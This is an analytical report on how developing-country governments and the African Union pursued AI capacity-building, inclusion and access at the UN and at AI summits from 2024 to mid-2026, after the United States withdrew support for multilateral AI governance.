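# Global South governments and AI governance after the US retreat

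## What developing countries asked for before the US retreat (to January 2025)

International AI governance consists of the agreements, standards and institutions that governments use to try to steer how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent, as governments began to hold summits and negotiate UN texts on AI in earnest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The United States helped lead these efforts until early 2025. Since then it has refused to back multilateral governance of AI, though it still joins some meetings and declarations. This report calls that partial withdrawal the "US retreat".

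By January 2025, developing-country governments already wanted the capacity to build and regulate AI, a say in the rules, and access to the technology. Most of them put these ahead of controls on the most advanced models. Whether the US retreat gave this agenda more room depends partly on whether "room" means influence over what international meetings discuss, new institutions, or money and computing power (the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models). A government can gain considerable influence over what meetings discuss without gaining any computing power.

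### Who was asking, and for what

"Global South" is a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. It has no fixed membership and covers India and Brazil as well as states where the power fails most days. At the UN, most of these governments negotiate jointly through the Group of 77 (G77), which 77 countries founded in 1964 and which now has more than 130 members. China aligns itself with the group, so the bloc speaks as "the G77 and China". Global Partners Digital (2023), a London organisation that follows internet policy, expected the bloc's position to matter a great deal in the UN negotiations of 2024 and 2025. The African Union (AU) has 55 member states. Their heads of state take the main decisions, their ministers meet as an Executive Council, and a Commission in Addis Ababa runs the organisation day to day.

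In UN usage, capacity-building means helping countries gain the skills, data, infrastructure and institutions they need to develop, use and regulate AI. The requests are often mundane. Those in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) include datasets in African languages, a steadier electricity supply, and training for judges, diplomats and civil servants.

Developing countries asked to be included where governments write the rules for AI, preferably at the UN, where every state has a seat. Inclusion also means being able to take part in the meetings. The African Union complained that most AI meetings take place in rich countries' cities, where travel is expensive, that African governments often lack information about them, and that some of the technical discussion is inaccessible to African experts.

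Access concerns the technology itself, including models, cloud services and, above all, computing power. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) reported that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models. It was the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023. Africa, with about 18% of the world's people, had 1.8% of its large data centres in 2023. This gap between countries that can develop and shape AI and those that can at most use it is usually called the AI divide. The advisory body called it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get, and instead proposed to "put a floor under the AI divide" through shared resources.

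The best-known intergovernmental meeting on AI of that period, however, dealt mainly with frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. This was the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier models. Frontier safety is work to prevent severe harm from these models, such as misuse in attacks or a loss of human control over them. Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* recounts that the summit and its successor in Seoul led several governments to set up national AI safety institutes.

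Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all supported this work by signing the Bletchley Declaration. But a government with no frontier developer in its country has little to regulate there, and it can reasonably see exclusion from the technology as the more immediate danger. It may also be more exposed than a rich country to cyberattacks that frontier models make easier, so the two concerns are less separate than they appear in diplomacy. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI listed several subjects that mattered to some regions but were largely missing from the major initiatives' agendas: the governance of training data, access to computing power, capacity development, discrimination against marginalised groups, and the use of AI in armed conflict.

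### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The advisory body backed the complaint about exclusion with a count of which UN member states were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. Of the 193 members, seven were party to all seven initiatives and 118 were party to none, a figure diplomats have quoted ever since.

The sample consisted of the 2019 AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and of the G20; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024; a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI; a 2023 statement by G7 ministers; the Bletchley Declaration; and the 2024 Seoul ministerial declaration. A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant document. Membership in the European Union or the African Union was not enough, which matters for Africa because the African Union has a seat in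 the G20 as a bloc. The body excluded purely regional initiatives and the UN's own texts, which were open to every member state.

In Africa, 48 of 54 countries were missing from all seven initiatives, as were 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of 23 countries in Eastern Europe was missing from all seven, and none in the UN's Western group was.

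The finding that only seven countries had joined all seven sampled initiatives follows largely from the choice of sample. One of the initiatives is a G7 statement, so only G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) could have joined them all. The count of 118 countries that had joined none is more informative, though it measures signatures, not influence. Some countries may have been absent by choice, because governments outside the OECD can adhere to its principles. The advisory body knew this, but replied that such openness might not bring in enough countries fast enough. Countries among the 118 could also have taken part in other AI governance efforts, because the count excludes regional texts such as the Santiago Declaration on AI, which twenty governments in Latin America and the Caribbean backed in 2023. Later accounts tend to omit these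 limits. For example, UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a September 2025 news item from the UN's social affairs department, describes the 118 as outside "any major AI governance initiatives" without mentioning the sample or the UN texts it excluded.

### Two resolutions and a compact

In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI, both without a vote.

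The United States led the first, resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it on 21 March. It is mainly about how governments and companies should handle AI systems. The Assembly called on states to stop using systems that they cannot operate in line with international human rights law, and encouraged safeguards such as testing and the labelling of AI-generated content. It also urged help for developing countries so that they could share in the benefits of AI.

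China led resolution 78/311 on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which focuses mainly on help for developing countries. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July with more than 140 co-sponsors and US support. The resolution urged richer countries to narrow the gap through training, joint research and the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms, with the UN playing a central role. It also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. This wording serves the interests of any country that wants to buy the technology, particularly China, which had objected to US export controls on advanced chips since 2022.

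Developing countries did not choose between the two resolutions. Given the length of the co-sponsor lists and the UN's 193 member states, at least 67 governments must have co-sponsored both. This was easy to do because both texts deal with civilian AI and aim to close the digital divide, though the emphasis of China's text was closer to what the G77 had been asking for. Co-sponsorship also committed governments to nothing, since both resolutions were non-binding and neither required anyone to pay for anything.

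The Global Digital Compact went further. World leaders adopted this agreement on digital cooperation in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad and likewise non-binding statement of UN aims. Just Security's *AI at UNGA79* sets out its AI provisions. States committed to helping developing countries build AI capacity, and to developing and sharing open-source software, including open AI models. They also committed to creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess the evidence on risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for all member states. One diplomat from a developed country and one from a developing country were to lead negotiations on the details. States asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for capacity-building.

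The advisory body had recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and governments promised both. It had also recommended a network of training centres with computing power to share, and a global fund that would collect money, computing time and models from governments and companies. Instead of agreeing to the fund, governments only requested options for voluntary financing. Even while the United States was taking part, states committed to institutions much more firmly than to resources.

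The speeches that week show that Global South governments shared priorities in 2024, but that some also worried about the technology itself. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, spoke of an "oligopoly of knowledge" and called for an "emancipatory" AI that reflects the needs of developing countries. Malawi's president, Lazarus Chakwera, said that AI as it stood gave some nations unfair advantages. Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone welcomed the Compact. But Gabriel Boric of Chile focused on AI's dangers and quoted Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm humanity. Peru's foreign minister warned of damage to elections, and the leaders of Vietnam and Mauritius wanted rules grounded in international law.

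### The African Union's strategy

The AU's Continental AI Strategy is the fullest statement of the agenda by any group of developing countries. Ministers adopted it in Accra on 18–19 July 2024, about two weeks after the UN General Assembly passed China's resolution.

Its summary lists five focus areas: using AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation. A later chapter adds governance and regulation as a sixth. These are divided into fifteen areas of action. Eight concern the use of AI or the means to build it (public services, priority sectors such as farming and health, private firms, start-ups, data and computing, skills, research, investment). Four deal with governance, ethics, technical safety standards and the integrity of information, and three with cooperation inside and outside Africa. Benefits and capabilities take up about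 sixteen pages and the chapter on risk fewer than four, although the three pages on governance are also largely about preventing harm.

The AU's list of AI risks includes the water and energy that data centres consume, bias, loss of privacy, lost jobs, disinformation, the misuse of indigenous knowledge and the AI divide. If going without AI is itself a harm, then a policy that slows the spread of AI also causes harm in safety terms, which someone who thinks mainly about frontier models will tend to overlook.

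The strategy does address severe risks. Its list of security threats to the digital sphere, political systems and physical infrastructure cites a British government paper on frontier AI. It also warns that military AI could wrongly predict a conflict and set off an arms race. The AU proposed an independent ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a significant potential effect on African societies. On paper, this is a stronger check than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but Africa has few developers it would apply to. The strategy barely covers loss of control, apart from a single clause that gives the AU Commission the task of leading Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks".

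The timetable is slow, with the core projects starting only in 2028. Phase 1, in 2025 and 2026, covers the groundwork of governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and an advisory board, and a review follows in 2027. The chapter on resources contains no funding figure. The AU wanted African governments and firms to provide most of the investment so that the continent would control its own AI. It also planned a regional fund with international money and two forums on financing.

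### What had come of it by late 2026

Phase 1 was nearly over by then, so it is fair to ask whether the groundwork existed. The AU said in a release that Future Media News (2025) carried in April 2025 that it was already supporting member states through a five-year implementation plan. Its clearest progress was in peace and security. An AU Advisory Group on AI advises on matters such as early warning, disinformation and military ethics, and must report every six months during its renewable four-year term, according to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*. Its chair, Samson Itodo, briefed the AU Peace and Security Council (2026) in April 2026, when ministers reaffirmed Africa's "sovereign right" to harness AI. In October 2025, the council had called for a common African position on AI in warfare, according to Amani Africa's *October Monthly Digest 2025* (2025). The advisory group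 looks like the security expert panel that the strategy had asked for, but the general advisory board and the ethics board are harder to trace.

The number of national AI strategies had grown slowly. Six African countries had a stand-alone strategy in July 2024. The Carnegie Endowment later listed fifteen national strategies and policies, a slightly wider category (reproduced in The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape*). Gabon was still finalising its strategy at the end of November 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*), and the East African Community had a regional draft before its ministers (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*).

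This partly delivers the less expensive half of the plan. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*, from mid-2026, warned that African states would keep negotiating one by one with the dominant powers unless they accepted the strategy as a binding common baseline. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, similarly valued the strategy as a way for African governments to settle their positions before international talks reach their final stages, a use that does not require data centres.

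China's resolution and the AU's strategy date from July 2024. The promise of a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue followed that September, when Joe Biden was still president and the United States was part of the consensus. By the time Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, UN agreements already included the developing countries' agenda and the two bodies meant to take it up.

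## US refusals and what passed without Washington (February 2025 to February 2026)

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. Participants came from more than 100 countries, compared with about 30 at Bletchley Park, where the series of summits began. The subject had also changed, and the official programme dealt mostly with investment, the use of AI, jobs, energy and access for poorer countries.

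### Paris: a statement without the United States

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" first among its six priorities. It stresses the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build AI capacity, cites the AU's strategy alongside the work of the OECD and the G7, and reaffirms the promise of a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue. Nine countries, including five developing ones (Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria), founded a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support projects on data, computing power, skills and financing. The statement does not specify an amount of money for any of this.

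By 12 February, 58 countries had signed, along with the European Union and the AU Commission, according to the list that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) released through the newswire CNW (2025). Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* reported that the number of countries later rose to 61. The February list included Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay in Latin America, and Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia and Thailand in Asia. It also included seven African countries (Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa), up from three at Bletchley. Africa's other 47 countries had not signed individually, which is about as many African countries as the UN advisory body had found outside all seven of the initiatives it sampled.

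Amani Abou-Zeid, the outgoing commissioner for infrastructure and energy, represented the AU in Paris. Her requests closely followed the strategy. According to the African Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025), she asked for investment in high-performance computing and skilled people, safeguards against AI that deepens inequality, and protection for African languages and culture.

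At the summit, the US vice president, JD Vance, warned against "excessive regulation", mainly with Europe in mind (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States did not sign, and Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that it gave no immediate reason. According to *France’s AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The United Kingdom also refused, for nearly the opposite reason, because its government wanted more clarity on global governance and more about national security.

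None of the reported US objections was to helping developing countries as such. But the objection to multilateralism conflicted directly with those countries' wish to have the rules written at the UN.

The US refusal does not seem to have opened any room for developing countries here. France had already moved the summit away from safety when it chose "action" as the theme, and Vance welcomed that change. On frontier safety, the signatories only praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The statement would have favoured access over safety with or without a US signature. The G77 may have benefited indirectly. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing processes, including the UN's.

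### Resolution 79/325 and what the G77 settled for

Costa Rica and Spain had meanwhile begun leading negotiations in New York over the two UN bodies. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Scientific Panel 40 members, who serve three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The panel must produce one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

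The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year alongside existing UN events, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments, companies and civil society groups can take part. Its co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. Neither body can make rules or deal with military AI.

Kenya negotiated for the G77 and China for eight months, and Iraq spoke for the bloc when the Assembly adopted the text. Iraq's delegate said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility", but that other governments should not mistake this for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities (Group of 77, 2025). Capacity-building came first among these. The others were a meaningful part in nominating experts, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity for both bodies under strong intergovernmental control. Iraq did not list the bloc's concessions,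 but successive drafts suggest some of them.

The bloc made gains on capacity-building. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the draft of 4 June, described the relevant topic for the Dialogue only as "capacity gaps". By August the topic also covered access to AI applications and help for developing countries to build capacity in high-performance computing. Negotiators also added open-source software and open AI models to the list of topics, and added a paragraph encouraging UN agencies to use the two bodies' work when they assist countries. Under the final text, the Secretary-General is to consider candidates from developing countries and candidates nominated by governments.

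The bloc did worse on the outcome clause. CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups, traces how the clause was weakened in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The draft of 24 June provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The draft of 17 July replaced it with a negotiated declaration. In the final version, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue merely consult governments to agree on "common understandings", which then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The two bodies' future is also uncertain, because the Assembly "may" decide during that review whether to extend their terms.

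The two bodies also got no new money. The UN Secretariat has to support them "within existing resources", and travel support for delegates from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions. The cost of attending meetings had been one of the AU's main complaints in 2024. Both funding provisions were already in the June draft, so they do not seem to have changed much in eight months of negotiation.

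The United States let all this pass, though it could easily have objected. On the same morning, its delegate demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Washington also had a policy on AI governance. A month earlier, the administration's AI Action Plan had criticised many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations". The weaker outcome clause may have made the resolution easier to tolerate, though it is unclear which governments had opposed the stronger versions. Developing countries obtained the founding mandate of both institutions with US consent.

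### The September speech and China's appeal

US tolerance ended within a month. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a Security Council debate on 24 September that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He also called concern about social equity, climate catastrophe and "so-called 'existential risks'" an ideological fixation. The US government stayed away when the General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

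In the speech, Kratsios also offered to help partner countries build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. Governments that mainly want access to the technology could accept this regardless of Washington's view of the UN. The offer would do little for those that want a say in the rules, because the administration intended to spread US standards abroad through US technology.

In the Security Council debate, several developing countries asked for the controls that Kratsios rejected. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* summarises their speeches. Panama's foreign minister urgently called for an international regulatory framework, and Sierra Leone's wanted global governance to limit the power of "a few countries and private companies". Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister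 complained that Africa had only 1% of the world's capacity to store and process data, and refused to let the continent become "a lab rat" for testing new technologies. Pakistan's defence minister spoke about autonomous munitions in that year's conflict with India and the danger that AI would make war easier to start. Neither new UN body can take up military uses of AI under resolution 79/325.

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers" in the same debate, plainly meaning US export controls. He appealed to developing countries more directly at the launch of the Dialogue, saying that they deserved a greater voice and that AI governance could not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). He also supported the UN as the "main channel" for governance, described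 Chinese training programmes for developing countries, and promoted an AI organisation that China had proposed in July.

Much of this resembled the position of the Group of 77 (2025). Iraq, speaking for the group at the same meeting, also wanted affordable financing, technology transfer, and "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" from the Dialogue. Ma described programmes and principles but did not mention a sum of money.

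### 117 to 2, and 72 who cast no vote

The Panel still needed its 40 members. UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres sent the Assembly a single list. On 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list, and the Assembly appointed the Panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said the UN had gone far beyond its proper role by creating the Panel, and complained that the selection of its members had not been transparent. She added that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The charge was strange because the Panel can only summarise research. It has two American and two Chinese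 members, the maximum for any nationality.

Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter" and repeated the bloc's demand for fair inclusion, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Mexico made the same complaint and praised the list for balancing regions and levels of technological development. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Most US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

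Two G77 members did not vote for the list, however. Paraguay voted against it with the United States, and Tunisia abstained. Neither appears among the speakers in the UN's summary, so their reasons are unclear. Ukraine, the other country to abstain, supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert on it.

The larger gap in support came from the 72 of 193 member states that cast no vote. The UN's summary lists only the countries that voted against or abstained, so it does not identify these 72, but many of them must have been developing countries. If all 27 EU members, Russia and China voted in favour, other countries cast at most 88 of the votes in favour. Even if all 88 came from the G77, which has more than 130 members, about 40 of its members cast no vote.

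There are several possible reasons for the 40 missing votes besides protest. Small missions miss votes, and a government that owes two years of UN contributions loses its vote. (At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough to avoid this.) In the August vote on the former Soviet republics, 59 members did not take part, so 72 is high but not extraordinary. Some governments may also have preferred not to cross Washington in public. The totals do not show which reasons applied, but they limit how much support the G77 can claim, because it spent eight months negotiating the Panel on behalf of all its members and roughly a third of them did not vote for it.

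### New Delhi: a declaration Washington could endorse

Four days after the vote, India opened the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first summit in the series to be held in a developing country. On 20 February Kratsios told participants that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. Late the next day India published the summit's declaration, which the United States supported.

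The number of endorsements again rose over time. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported 88 countries and international organisations on 23 February. A list attached to the text has 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, reported 92 signatories as of March. The 87 countries include China, Russia, Iran, Paraguay and twelve African countries. Nigeria and South Africa, which had both signed in Paris, are not on the list, and neither is the AU Commission.

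The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven pillars: human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, "democratizing AI resources", and economic growth and social good. Most come with a voluntary initiative. These include a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to promote access to basic AI resources; a Global AI Impact Commons, where countries can find and copy successful uses of AI; and a network to pool research capabilities among scientific institutions. The endorsers only "take note" of most of these initiatives, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of about two pages.

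These subjects are close to what developing countries had been asking for, so the South Centre praised India for placing their needs at the heart of the global agenda and hoped that the UN bodies would build on the result. But the declaration's wording also helps explain why the United States could endorse it. In Paris the Americans had reportedly objected to multilateralism, inclusivity and diversity. The New Delhi text contains none of those three words, nor the word "governance". It also omits the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the Paris signatories had reaffirmed. It refers to "all countries" but never to "developing countries", and it still covers energy, but as a matter of efficiency.

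Safety fared no better than governance. The pillar on "Secure and Trusted AI" mentions security, industry-led voluntary measures, and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, but the words "safety" and "risk" are absent. Separately, leading AI companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages, which is useful to countries whose languages the models handle badly. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, told Nolan that participants had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but none of this reached the official outcome.

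India, the host, did much better at attracting investment. Its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology in the country over two years, much of it from Indian conglomerates. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. These were commercial investments, which companies make where they see customers, and the declaration gave poorer countries no claim on any of the money. During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains.

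Within nine days, the United States had voted against a UN panel of scientists and endorsed an international declaration on access to AI. The two decisions are consistent, because Washington opposed UN institutions and anything that resembled regulation but accepted voluntary cooperation that might spread American technology. Kratsios told the summit that real AI sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic, and that America wanted to help.

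### Did rejection make the UN irrelevant and leave a vacuum for China?

After the September speech, Laura Caroli and Matt Mande had argued in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* that US rejection would substantially reduce the Dialogue's relevance in the near term, because meaningful global governance is difficult without the leading holder of the technology. They also expected it to reinforce a leadership vacuum that China appeared ready to fill. They still considered the Dialogue a powerful symbol of political will, and saw the Global South's growing participation as one of its clearest signals.

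The first claim is right about rules for frontier AI, because no agreement among 117 governments can bind American developers if their own government refuses to apply it. But resolution 79/325 did not give the new bodies the task of binding developers. The Panel's forty scientists can assess research, and governments can compare their laws, without US approval. By appointing the Panel, the Assembly showed that Washington could not block an institution that most other governments wanted.

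US rejection probably does more damage on access, which developing countries care about more. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan, so a Dialogue with a mandate to discuss high-performance computing in poor countries needs at least one of them to supply it. Caroli and Mande pointed out that Microsoft and Meta attended the launch without their government. The UN therefore still has some contact with companies that own the infrastructure, but attending did not commit them to providing any chips.

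The evidence for a Chinese takeover is weaker. Developing countries and mid-sized Western ones filled most of the visible positions. Costa Rica and Spain steered the negotiations, Kenya bargained on behalf of the G77, El Salvador and Estonia became the first co-chairs of the Dialogue, and India hosted the summit. China has two of the Panel's 40 seats. In March 2026 the Panel's members elected Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Yoshua Bengio of Canada as co-chairs.

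Offices are an imperfect measure of influence, though, because China can be heard without them. The G77's stated priorities on AI are nearly the same as China's, and when the two agree, an outsider cannot easily tell which one is leading. Their differences would become easier to see once developing countries asked who would pay.

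## The Geneva dialogue and the missing money (January to July 2026)

On 13 January 2026, a month before the vote on the Panel, the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, held a first consultation in New York on the July meeting. The Group of 77 told them that discussions of AI governance had to come with finance, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". China counts itself as a developing country, so the group was asking little of it.

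### What the G77 asked for and what it got

By April the co-chairs had proposed four themes, which the United Nations put out for comment: the opportunities and effects of AI, bridging AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 on 8 April, accepted all four and then listed what was missing. Finance was near the top of the list, including the Global Fund on AI, which would pay for basic AI capacity in the poorest countries. The co-chairs' paper had not mentioned the fund. The bloc also wanted to discuss the energy and water that data centres use, and the critical minerals in AI hardware, which often come from developing countries. It asked for attention to jobs, the accountability of technology companies, and "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's term for sanctions that countries impose without the Security Council.

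The rest of the list was practical. Many G77 delegations are small, so the bloc wanted no two sessions to overlap. It asked for more time with the Panel's experts, a longer, undivided segment for governments' speeches, and an update on the travel support that resolution 79/325 had provided for. It also asked about interpretation, how delegations would sign up to speak, whether member states would co-chair the thematic sessions, and whether governments and companies would be able to arrange partnerships or pledges.

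The co-chairs settled most of the small questions. In *Thematic Co-Leads for the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, López and Tammsaar (2026) told delegations to sign up through the UN's online system for speakers. One member state and one non-government representative were to chair each thematic session, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Interpretation was available in six languages.

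Time was a bigger problem. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the session on AI's opportunities and the session on bridging AI divides for the same time on the first afternoon. In April the G77 had thanked the co-chairs for avoiding this overlap. A delegation with one AI specialist had to choose between the two subjects the bloc cared about most. The Panel had an hour to present its report. Governments had two hours in that day's high-level segment, which would have given each attending minister less than two minutes.

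The results of the travel support are unclear. About 30 UN members sent no delegation, and CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request for help with visas for participants from the Global South.

The co-chairs' summary clearly reflected the bloc's main theme. The short version in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence". One is that AI can help development provided that "capacity, not access alone, is built", which is very close to the G77's argument. Another is that closing the divides in computing power, data and skills requires "sustained investment". The other two are human rights, especially the protection of children, and international cooperation. The co-chairs called the UN "a distinctive convening platform" for such cooperation, while the G77 had wanted it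 to have a "central role". None of the four areas mentions the Global Fund, sanctions, minerals or the environment.

Secretary-General António Guterres took up part of the environmental request in his opening speech, which is in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He asked every major AI company to disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of its systems and to run its data centres on renewable energy by 2030, but he did not mention minerals.

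By then the G77 had shortened its own list. On 8 May it spoke of measures that "restrict technology flows", a milder phrase than the one it had used in April. In Geneva it left out sanctions and minerals, and it asked governments to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into operation but did not name the Global Fund. Uruguay gave no reason for the changes, and a bloc of more than 130 governments may have found the vaguer wording easier to agree on. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) was more direct, calling for the fund by name and for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" instead of declarations of intent.

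### Did governments want capacity and everyone else safety?

Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers, civil society groups and individuals. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN telecommunications agency, reported the most quoted result, that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

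The questionnaire, reproduced in the OECD's submission, let respondents select up to four of seven themes from resolution 79/325. A government could select both safety and capacity-building, so the results do not show that the Global South chose capacity over safety. The published ranking presumably reflects how many respondents in each group selected each theme.

The question also combined two criteria, since respondents were choosing priorities "for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". The OECD explained its choices by what it could contribute. Governments run, fund or receive training programmes, so they have a practical reason, which a human rights group lacks, to tick capacity-building.

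The governments were also not all from developing countries. ITU's release does not give the number of governments that replied or break down their answers by region, so readers cannot tell whether Kenya and Norway answered differently. Capacity-building is also the least contentious item on the list, and a rich government loses nothing by choosing it.

Many of the respondents who put safety first were probably from the Global South. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The Global South Alliance's civil society submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), called for governments to agree on "AI red lines", which are uses of AI they would treat as unacceptable because of the risks to human rights and democracy. Some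 of the disagreement is therefore between governments and campaigners in the same countries.

Respondents who favoured safety in this survey did not necessarily want controls on frontier AI. The option on the form was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", a phrase that UN texts use for everything from biased software to deepfakes. Respondents largely agreed that the process should continue after July, and more than 500 submissions asked for this.

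### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government.

Only 121 countries had cast a vote of any kind on the Panel in February. If the 163 that attended were all UN members, at least 42 of them had not voted. Attending a meeting takes less courage than voting against the United States, but the turnout suggests that many of the governments that didn't vote in February were still interested in the subject.

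The United States also took part, at a low level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Aneja and Gupta overstate when they refer to "the absence of the United States", but their description of the country as "peripheral" to the meeting seems fair. Washington had boycotted the launch of the Dialogue ten months earlier, so sending an adviser was a small step back towards it.

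The Scientific Panel had published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. "We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said at the launch, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). The Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, has the remaining tenth.

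Uruguay told the meeting that the report confirmed many of the concerns developing countries had raised. The report supports them on concentration, and on the point that the AI divide involves influence over the technology as well as access to it. But China's 15% share is awkward for the Group of 77, which had complained in May that a few countries and companies, "mainly from the North", controlled data, infrastructure and computing power. The North does hold most of it, but China, the second-largest holder, negotiates alongside the G77.

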